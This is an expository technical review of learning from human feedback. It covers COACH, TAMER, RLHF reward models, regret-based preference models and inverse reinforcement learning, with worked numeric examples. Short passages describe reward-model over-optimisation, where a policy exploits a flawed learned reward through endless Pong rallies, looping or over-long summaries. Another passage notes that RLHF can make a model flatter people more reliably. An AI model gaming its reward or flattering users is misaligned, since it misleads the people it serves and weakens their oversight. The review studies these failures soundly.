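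Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited it. COACH handled all three kinds, which is the case for using it, but it needed a different λ for task feedback. The improvement trainer had an advantage over any human trainer because it could read the learner's policy and calculate the values exactly.

The 29% failure rate for the simulated TAMER may exaggerate how badly the original algorithm would do. According to the paper's update rule, the simulated version added each signal, multiplied by the learning rate, to a running total for the action, whereas Knox and Stone's original uses regression, which can follow feedback that changes.

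### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, who could not see the robot's processed camera image, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. Feedback of +1 or −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, which fades by half in about 0.45 seconds. Feedback of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to fade by half.

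The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes:

- It followed a pink ball.
- It approached the ball from a distance and backed away when close.
- It backed away from the ball when close and turned away from it at a distance.
- It went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.
- It drove to the cylinder.

For the last of these, the trainer used what animal trainers call lure training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder. A reward of +4 on arrival reinforced everything the robot had done on the way.

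TAMER learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball but failed at the other two. It had no way to reward a long sequence of actions, so lure training did not work. It also tended to forget. After learning what to do at the cylinder, the robot drifted off course when it had to return to the ball.

The researchers built a small test to show why. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay still by giving a burst of rapid rewards, which TAMER added together into a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

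Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so the prediction for staying falls, and once it drops below 3, the robot moves. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

This is a real weakness in TAMER, because trainers do reduce their praise as a learner improves. But the robot study is a weak comparison of the two algorithms. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used graded and fading praise, and the results are qualitative. The robot also used a variant of the COACH update that changes the scores behind the action probabilities more directly, so the convergence result does not strictly apply to it. The 2021 review describes COACH as a potentially better alternative to TAMER, but states that it is unclear how COACH compares with versions of TAMER that also learn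 from the environment's reward.

### A gap in the guarantee, and a repair

A trainer may give feedback other than the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of feedback: the reward for each step, the advantage, and "policy feedback", which is 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 when it doesn't.

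They object that COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, a learner that goes left collects rewards of 4 and then 10, while one that goes right collects 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so right is better if γ is below 0.6. They argue that COACH compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and goes left whatever γ is.

The example works only if the trace fades slowly. With a trace that decays by λ, COACH credits the step to the left with 4 + 10λ, so setting λ equal to γ gives the correct choice. COACH also gives the tenth step of an episode as much weight as the first, although the policy gradient discounts later visits to a state. Changing λ cannot correct this difference, which can matter when the same parameters control behaviour in many states, as they do in a neural network.

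In their abstract, Shah and colleagues write that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback. But in the body of the paper, they accept MacGlashan's argument that COACH should converge under advantage feedback, so their criticism concerns reward and policy feedback.

Their repair, episodic COACH or E-COACH, restarts the trace at the beginning of each episode, does not let it fade, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ:

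θ ← θ + αγᵗfe.

Over an episode, this multiplies ∇π/π for each action by the discounted sum of the feedback from that action onwards. On average, the result is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. If the feedback is the reward, the sum averages to Q. If it is the advantage, the later advantages average to zero, leaving only the action's own. In both cases, E-COACH converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, which is a point where the gradient is zero but some small change would still help.

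Policy feedback needs another step, because the feedback now defines a different task from the one the trainer cares about. Shah and colleagues prove that if every policy that is optimal for the feedback is also optimal for the real task, then

0 ≤ V* − V ≤ Wδ,

where V* is the best possible return and V is the return of the policy that E-COACH learns. W is the largest size a return can have, and δ limits how far the learned action probabilities are from those of an optimal policy for the feedback. If W is 10 and δ is 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.5. But the theorem assumes that δ is small, and a method that may stop at a local optimum cannot promise this. W also has to cover every state the learner can reach, although the paper defines it using only the start.

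The proof has a more serious limitation for tasks that end. To show that the target policy is optimal under policy feedback, Shah and colleagues sum its feedback as the infinite series 1 + γ + γ² + …. This assumes the learner keeps acting forever, but if the episode ends at the goal, the feedback ends there too.

Suppose the dog is one step from home and γ is 0.9. Going in earns 1. Stepping back and forth forever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Pacing earns more than going in whenever γ is above about 0.62, so the policy that maximizes the feedback is no longer the trainer's target, and the theorem does not apply. The trainer could restore the result by continuing to give 1 at every step after the dog gets home.

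Shah and colleagues simulated each algorithm ten times on a ten-by-ten grid and report that E-COACH and Q-learning maximised reward under all three kinds of feedback. But MacGlashan and colleagues tested a Q-learner with similar action feedback and a discount factor of 0.99, and it fell into this kind of cycle.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to a neural network that chooses actions from raw images. As Warnell's group had done for Deep TAMER, they first trained the image-processing layers without feedback, in this case using 10,000 pictures of the environment. The trainer's feedback then adjusted only two small layers.

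Arumugam and colleagues made two further changes to get more out of each signal. The learner stores short windows of experience, each ending with a signal from the trainer, and repeatedly learns from random batches of them. The update also includes a second term, called entropy regularisation, which keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely and the trainer sees an effect quickly. The learner always takes the most likely action because random choices would make its behaviour hard to judge, though the researchers acknowledge that the theory behind their update requires them.

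Deep COACH was tested in the video game Minecraft, slowed down to give trainers time to react. In one task the learner had to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to walk clockwise round the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but in the walking task it stopped frequently and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH, with a linear policy, did badly at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating a single action.

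Two of the authors acted as trainers, and the study had five trials of one task and three of the other. The researchers left tests with ordinary users for later. Feedback declined as the learner improved, as the advantage model predicts, but tired trainers could produce the same decline.

Reusing old feedback is also a problem if feedback depends on the policy. In the three-action example, the trainer praises the middle action while the learner is still taking the worst one. If the learner stores that praise and reuses it, the praise continues to reinforce the middle action even after the learner usually takes the best one. Deep COACH multiplies each stored gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the learner took it. This corrects for the change in how often the learner takes the action, but not for the change in the trainer's feedback, which would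 now be negative. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses late in training, which they attribute to a few updates from stored experience.

### What trainers know about the policy

If trainers have to estimate the learner's policy, showing it to them might help. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, gave people a virtual dog in a corridor of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog started next to the door and had to learn to go right from every tile. To teach this, a trainer had to drive the dog away from the door and then bring it back, so she had to change her feedback for the same step during training.

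Every participant could see the dog's current preferences and the action it planned to take on each tile. About half could also see in advance how each position of the feedback slider would change both. This preview did not significantly affect how often people succeeded, and it only slightly reduced the number of steps successful participants needed.

Success depended more on the learner. People successfully trained about half of the Q-learners with a discount factor of zero, but fewer than a quarter of those with a discount factor of 0.9. A computed optimal teacher needed 11 steps on average, while people who succeeded needed more than 20. The study suggests that seeing a policy is not enough to teach it well, but it does not test how well people estimate advantages, because none of these learners used COACH.

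Chuang and colleagues also shuffled the feedback each participant gave for each state and action and fed it to 1,000 simulated Q-learners per participant, none of which learned the task. If participants had always given the same feedback for the same state and action, shuffling would have changed nothing, so they must have varied their feedback over time. Some of the learners may also have failed because their random moves took them along different paths.

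### Feedback in words

The learner's progress also affects the kind of feedback people choose. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 human teachers with 104 human learners. The learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The teacher could see the shapes' values and sent messages after each of ten rounds.

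Sumers and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the 1,040 messages into three types. Evaluative messages assess what the learner did ("good job"), imperative ones name a better action, and descriptive ones explain what is valuable, such as a particular colour. Evaluation appeared in 63% of rounds, description in 34%, and imperatives in only 6%.

Teachers began with more description and moved towards evaluation as learners improved, but they went back towards description when learners scored badly in round six. This reversal is useful evidence because tiredness or habit would not explain it. However, it is a correlation in one game, and it shows a change in the type of message rather than in the sign of feedback for the same action.

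This could help a learner that understands words. "Good job" is informative only if the learner knows which behaviour it refers to and what standard the teacher has in mind, whereas "Yellow is bad" remains true however the learner behaves.

### Recent work

More recent methods collect feedback on the learner's current behaviour without requiring people to calculate an advantage. With *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer picks from a few options to indicate how the learner should change the action it just took. The right answer depends on what the learner did, but the trainer does not need to know the learner's average performance or provide the best action.

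*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of MacGlashan's proof. The method asks people for new comparisons before every policy update and uses them to estimate the current policy's advantage. For example, if people preferred one option 73% of the time, the estimated difference in value under a logistic model would be about 1. People also judge whether behaviour is harmless, and the method uses their answers to enforce a safety constraint. The trainer no longer has to guess the learner's policy. However, the method needs an estimate for every state and action at every update, which would take a very large number of judgements outside small environments.

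In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a language model writes a draft, a judge scores and comments on it, and the model writes a second version after seeing the comments. Training then teaches the model to produce the improved version without seeing them. The judge always comments on a draft by the current model, so the comments stay relevant as the model changes.

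*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes human feedback as policy-dependent and best represented as an advantage, citing MacGlashan and colleagues. Their dog experiment supports the claim of policy dependence better than the claim about advantage. Bahrpeyma also classifies iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers update a reward model as the policy changes, as learning from policy-dependent preferences. In that process, the policy determines which outputs people compare, which can happen even if their standards never change.

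## Comparisons and learned reward models

A trainer who responds to every step has to be present for as long as the learner trains. That is practical for a robot that learns in two minutes, but deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people compare clips from a small sample of the learner's behaviour, trained a reward model on their choices, and used the model to evaluate the rest.

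### From comparisons to a policy

The usual way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers to the same question have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the trainer prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)].

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. When the options are video clips, r₁ and r₂ are their total rewards. The Elo system in chess similarly predicts who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

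Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's choices as probable as possible. The standard loss is the average of −log P over those choices. Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. The best fit makes A four times as likely to win as B, so the difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss falls from 0.69, its value when the rewards are equal, to 0.50. Rewards of 101.39 and 100 would fit as well as 1.39 and 0, because P depends only on the difference.

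Reward models use a neural network to predict rewards for answers that nobody has compared, though a single compared pair would not require one. For language models, developers usually build this network by replacing the final layer of a pretrained model with one that outputs a single number, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind these methods (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

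The last step is to train the policy. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

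If the reference policy gives A 30% of the time and B 70%, and τ is 1, the weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so the probability of A rises to 63%. With τ = 0.5, it rises to 87%. With no penalty, the policy would always give A, even though two of the ten people preferred B.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at once. The learner acted and trained on rewards predicted by a reward model. A program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and sent them to people to compare. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Most of the people were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison.

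On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run.

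The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, though the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Current practice

Liu and colleagues describe a standard sequence for training language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, and finally optimise the policy, often with PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

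Many of these methods treat each prompt as a separate task that ends with the answer. As far as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues know, comparisons of whole conversations are not yet a common part of training (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025).

This process still uses the advantage, but the trainer no longer has to supply it. PPO subtracts an estimate of the policy's average reward from the reward of each answer. A related algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and their advantages are −2, −1 and +3. With a reward model, the program recalculates these numbers at every update, whereas COACH needs a person to estimate them and keep revising them as the learner improves.

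### When the baseline cancels

People might still have the policy in mind when they compare answers. Suppose a trainer judges each answer by its advantage under the current policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues propose for praise. When she compares two answers to one prompt, the difference between them is

A(x,y₁) − A(x,y₂) = [Q(x,y₁) − V(x)] − [Q(x,y₂) − V(x)] = Q(x,y₁) − Q(x,y₂).

The baseline V(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If the task ends after the answer, Q is the reward, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choice whether the trainer compares advantages or rewards.

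In the flower-bed grid, going left has an advantage of +0.85 for a dog that used to walk through the bed and −0.15 for one that used to go right. Going right has advantages of +1.00 and 0, respectively. Going right is better by 0.15 for both dogs, so a trainer who would praise the first dog for going left and scold the second would still prefer the right-hand route for both if asked to compare the routes.

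This works only if both options start from the same state. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally started from different states, so the two baselines could differ. They acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret, but the method still worked.

When a trainer rates answers one at a time, there is no second answer to cancel the baseline. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are worth 4 on average, and it gives one worth 6. A trainer who rates the advantage, meaning how much better an answer is than the current average, gives it +2. Later, when the average has risen to 7, an answer worth 7 gets 0. A reward model trained on both ratings would learn to score the answer worth 6 above the one worth 7.

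Comparisons also stop being independent of the policy when the conversation continues. In that case

Q(x,y) = r(x,y) + γE[V(x′)],

where x′ is the conversation after the user's next message. Two answers usually lead to different conversations, so V(x′) does not cancel, and it depends on how well the model will handle what comes next.

Suppose a user's computer won't start. One answer suggests a likely fix, which is worth 2 and ends the conversation. The other asks what is on the screen, which is worth 0 in itself. The model's next answer will then be worth 5 if it is good at using the user's reply and 1 if it is not. With γ = 1, a trainer who took the value of that next answer into account would prefer the question about 95% of the time for the good model and 27% for the weak one.

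### Judging by regret

A trainer may not know what the learner would do next. She could instead assume that everything after the clip goes as well as possible. Knox and Stone, who designed TAMER, explored this idea with a larger group. In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the usual assumption is that people compare the summed rewards of two clips, and the proposed alternative is that they compare regret:

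regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)], summing over the steps of the clip.

V* and Q* are the values under an optimal policy, so regret measures how much return the clip's actions lose compared with optimal actions. Each term is a negated advantage, measured against the optimal policy rather than the learner's current policy.

For example, suppose the learner receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The first clip has zero regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the learner wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

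To test this on people, the researchers taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs and gains along the way. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly speaking, the two models gave people's actual choices probabilities of 57% and 54%.

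Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model does better. It also needed fewer comparisons to produce a near-optimal policy, although both models produced one with enough data. Without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected only to help it, the summed-reward model did worse than acting at random. The researchers also proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret determines which policies are optimal, while preferences based on summed reward may not.

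This does not show that preferences depend on the learner's policy. Under the regret model, people would choose the same clip no matter how much the learner had improved, and no learner was training while participants chose. Regret would explain why participants in MacGlashan's experiment scolded the steady dog, but not why they praised the improving one.

People's choices also depend on how researchers elicit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants each clip's regret or summed reward, or trained them to use one of these measures. Participants' choices then closely matched the preference model based on that measure. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller and less consistent effect. When participants applied their training to a new task, their choices no longer matched one of the two models, perhaps because they were tired.

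### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

People may judge by regret while the software fits their choices as if they judged by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting "reward function" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, rather than of the reward.

Treating the optimal advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one, so the most a learner can earn is zero, which it gets by always taking the best action. The learner does not need reinforcement learning, since it can pick the action with the highest advantage. In experiments, Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

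Errors in the estimated scores cause the problem. Adding a constant to the score of every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the data do not ensure that the best action scores exactly zero. If the scores around some loop have a positive sum, the learner can circle forever. If every loop has a negative sum, the learner will try to end the task, even when it should continue.

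Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids. In 75 of them, treating the scores as rewards gave a different return from picking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of a task moved the best scores closer to zero but did not remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues had avoided it by making every task continue indefinitely.

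A learned advantage can also become outdated when the environment changes. The dog's optimal advantage at the start is 0 for going right and −0.15 for going left, and under these scores going right still ranks higher after a fence has blocked that path. In this respect a learned advantage is closer to a policy than to a reward function.

Developers train chatbots on one answer at a time, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, although a conversation may go on for many turns. If the reward model has learned an optimal advantage, picking the highest-scoring answer is correct even in a long conversation, which resolves the inconsistency without changing the software.

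But judging by regret assumes the model will handle the later turns optimally. In the example of the broken computer, a trainer who judges this way prefers the question even if the current model would make poor use of the user's reply. Training on her choices could make a weak model worse until it learns to use what users tell it.

Some recent methods again account for the policy explicitly. According to *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), earlier regret-based methods treat every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it, so they can attribute a bad result to chance when the policy caused it. The paper proposes taking into account the policy that actually produced the clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts regret to the KL-penalised training of language models. Chance in the environment does not cause the same confusion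 in that setting, but the paper argues that regret is still useful, for instance when people compare intermediate steps of reasoning.

### Reward models trained on old outputs

The policy also affects a reward model by determining which outputs people see. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons in this test came from the game's score, so the judge's standards could not have changed. The reward model failed because it was trained only on the agent's early play.

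Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people see levels off or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that over-optimisation can happen even with unlimited data.

Suppose people like summaries best at about 100 words, and a simple reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The original policy writes summaries of 20 to 60 words, so the reward model learns from comparisons of these that longer is better. Training the policy against this reward model then pushes its summaries to 150 words and beyond. A million more comparisons of short summaries would not help, because "longer is better" is correct for summaries of that length.

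The reward model that best fits the old policy's outputs is generally not the best fit for the new policy's outputs. The policy gradient then points in the wrong direction, and training may never reach the best policy. This argument requires the assumption, made by Ackermann and colleagues, that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems realistic.

Their remedy is to reuse the old comparisons but count some more than others. If π₁ is the policy that produced the answers and π is the current one, each comparison gets the weight

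w = π(winner) π(loser) / [π₁(winner) π₁(loser)].

A pair counts six times as much if the current policy is three times as likely to give the winning answer and twice as likely to give the losing one. In the summary example, this would give more weight to the longest of the old summaries, but it would not help much if they were all far too short. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that real data rarely cover enough cases to guarantee that a reward model recovers the true rewards.

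The formula contains no term for the trainer because her probability of choosing the winner appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. This cancellation is valid only if her preference between two given answers does not depend on the policy. The cancellation of V supports that assumption for single answers to one prompt, but the assumption may be false for longer conversations.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model between stages of policy training and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. With Pythia 1B, a small language model, three stages raised the share judged better than the reference from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the share rose from 80.5% to 89.6%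 in a single run. The gain was similar when GPT-4.1 Nano provided the comparisons and judged the results.

A separate experiment, with one run of each method, suggests that much of the improvement came from the change to the penalty:

| Training method | Share judged better than the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
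| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 percentage points gained by the two-stage method. The weights could have had little effect, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to limit noise, which by itself turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method, so training in stages seems to help. The results are weaker evidence that reweighting old comparisons fixes the reward model.

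### What fresh comparisons can fix

A more direct solution is to keep asking people about the current policy's outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. People can then correct the reward model on the new kinds of output the policy produces. For example, if summaries grow to 150 words, people will say they are too long. Ackermann and colleagues agree that this would work but consider it slow and expensive.

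A reward model that is too simple will be accurate only near its latest data, so people have to keep providing comparisons. The comparisons also have to cover a range of behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that if the learner visits only a narrow set of situations, its clips look alike and people's choices between them provide little information. The paper's method adds demonstrations to the comparisons.

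In longer conversations, old comparisons can become wrong as well as unrepresentative. Suppose a trainer judges each reply by what the model is likely to say next. While the model is weak, she prefers a reply that suggests a fix over one that asks about the screen. Once the model has improved, she prefers the one that asks. A reward model trained on both comparisons gets contradictory labels for the same pair. Reweighting changes how much each label counts but not which reply it favors, so developers would have to discard the old comparison or ask the trainer again.

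Collecting new comparisons also does not correct mistakes that people make consistently. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, training on more of their comparisons will only make the model flatter them more reliably.

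## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

A trainer who can do the task herself can show the learner what to do instead of judging its attempts. The learner could copy her actions, or it could work out what she was trying to achieve and plan its own way of achieving it. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do the latter.

The input is an environment without a reward function (MDP\R) and either a complete policy or some demonstrations. The output is a reward function that explains the behaviour.

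Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the current state, a policy π is optimal when, for every state s and action a,

Σ T(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′),

summing over next states s′. V is the value of π under the candidate reward function, so the condition means that no other action leads to better states on average. The reward for the current state is missing because it is the same whatever the learner does next, as the derivation in Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, makes clear.

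If the reward is zero everywhere, so is V, and both sides equal zero. The all-zero reward function therefore fits any demonstration, whether the trainer led the dog round the flower bed or back and forth through it. Many other reward functions usually fit too, so every method needs a way to choose among them. Ng and Russell preferred a reward function under which the demonstrated policy beats the next best by as much as possible.

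### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need to find the right reward function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. For a driver, the features might include the current lane and whether the car has just hit another car.

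The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The expected return is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the trainer's, their returns differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do about as well as the trainer without knowing what she values.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and repeats these steps:

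1. It finds the weights, with a length of at most 1, for which the trainer beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. If the margin is ε or less, it stops.
3. Otherwise it finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

Suppose the dog's features are reaching home and entering the flower bed. The trainer demonstrates the right-hand path, so her feature expectations are (0.81, 0). The learner's first policy goes through the bed, which gives (0.81, 1). The weights that best separate the two are (0, −1), a penalty for the bed and no reward for home. One of the best policies for these weights is to pace along the bottom row forever, which gives (0, 0). The trainer's path now has to score higher than both policies, and the weights that achieve this by the largest margin are about (0.78, −0.63). The best policy for these weights is the right-hand path, so the learner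 matches the trainer and the algorithm stops.

The dog now behaves perfectly, but the learned weights are wrong. In the original reward function, the penalty for entering the flower bed is as large as the reward for reaching home, while in the learned one it is only about 80% as large. This difference affects the dog's behavior if the house moves to the top middle cell and fences block every way round the bed. Crossing the bed then returns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 under the original reward function, so the dog should stay where it is. Under the learned one, crossing returns −0.63 + 0.9 × 0.78, or about +0.07, so the dog walks through the flowers.

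Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. Their guarantee covers only performance in the environment where the trainer gave her demonstrations. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the learned reward function to a classifier that distinguishes the trainer from the policies tried so far.

The algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order k/[(1 − γ)²ε²], ignoring a logarithmic factor. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

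m ≥ 2k/[ε(1 − γ)]² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With two features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 1,750. This is a worst case, and the method can work with far less.

In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm two minutes of simulated highway driving in each of five styles. They inspected the policies it produced for each style and chose one. The chosen policies resembled the demonstrations in every case, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned weights mostly made sense, but when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was slightly positive.

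### Belief over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep many candidate reward functions and assign each a probability. Their observation model is the Boltzmann model from earlier, applied to each action in a demonstration:

P(a|s,R) = exp[αQ*(s,a)] / Σ exp[αQ*(s,b)],

summing over the actions b available in state s. Q* is the action value under R if the trainer acts optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably she chooses good actions. Bayes' rule then gives

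P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a|s,R),

multiplying over all the demonstrated steps.

Suppose the learner knows that the trainer wants the dog home, which is worth 1, but not whether she minds it walking on the flower bed. It considers two reward functions equally likely. One gives −1 for entering the bed and the other gives 0. The values of the first step are:

| First step | Q* if she minds the bed | Q* if she does not |
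|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Up, into the bed | −0.19 | 0.81 |

In the first demonstration, she takes the right-hand path. With α = 5, the probability that she starts by going right is 68% if she minds the bed and 41% if she does not. Her next step is equally likely in both cases, because the bed is not next to the corner. At the last step she could again have entered the bed, and the probability that she goes home instead is 72% if she minds the bed and 56% if she does not. The whole demonstration is about 2.1 times as likely if she minds the bed as if she does not, so the learner's belief that she minds it rises from 50% to 68%.

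In the second demonstration, she takes the long way round on the left. This route is worse under both reward functions, but it is stronger evidence that she minds the bed, because she passes it three times without stepping in. The demonstration is about 3.6 times as likely if she minds the bed, and the learner's belief that she does rises to 88%. If she had walked straight through the bed, that belief would have fallen to 3%. With α = 5, a trainer who minds the bed would step into it from the start less than 0.5% of the time, so one careless demonstration can outweigh a good one.

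Under this model, the first demonstration is also evidence against the all-zero reward function. That function makes every action equally good, so the model predicts that the trainer moves at random and gives the demonstration a probability of about 6%, compared with 34% if she minds the bed.

A prior can express other expectations, for example that most states have a reward near zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, to choose a policy, the learner should optimise the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The same average minimises the expected squared error when estimating the reward function itself. Both results assume that the prior and the model of the trainer are correct. The paper also proves that its sampling algorithm converges quickly under certain conditions, but this does not show that the answer is what the trainer wants. The calculation also wrongly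 treats the denominator in the observation model as a constant. The denominator depends on R, and leaving it out favours reward functions that are high everywhere.

In simulations on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward function than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. These results are evidence about recovering the objective, which a performance guarantee does not provide, but only for simulated demonstrators.

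### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves another choice open, because many policies, and mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the trainer's features and is otherwise as close to uniform as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path ζ is

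P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z,

where f_ζ is the path's total for each feature, θ contains the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The learner adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient is the trainer's average feature totals minus those the model predicts. If the model predicts 0.3 visits to the flower bed per walk and the trainer never visits it, the weight on flower-bed visits falls. When the two totals match, the gradient is zero. This again guarantees the learner's performance, because it gets as much reward as the trainer on average, whatever her real weights are.

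Ziebart and colleagues' model differs from the Bayesian one because it compares whole paths instead of individual actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the other two, even though the separate route is no better.

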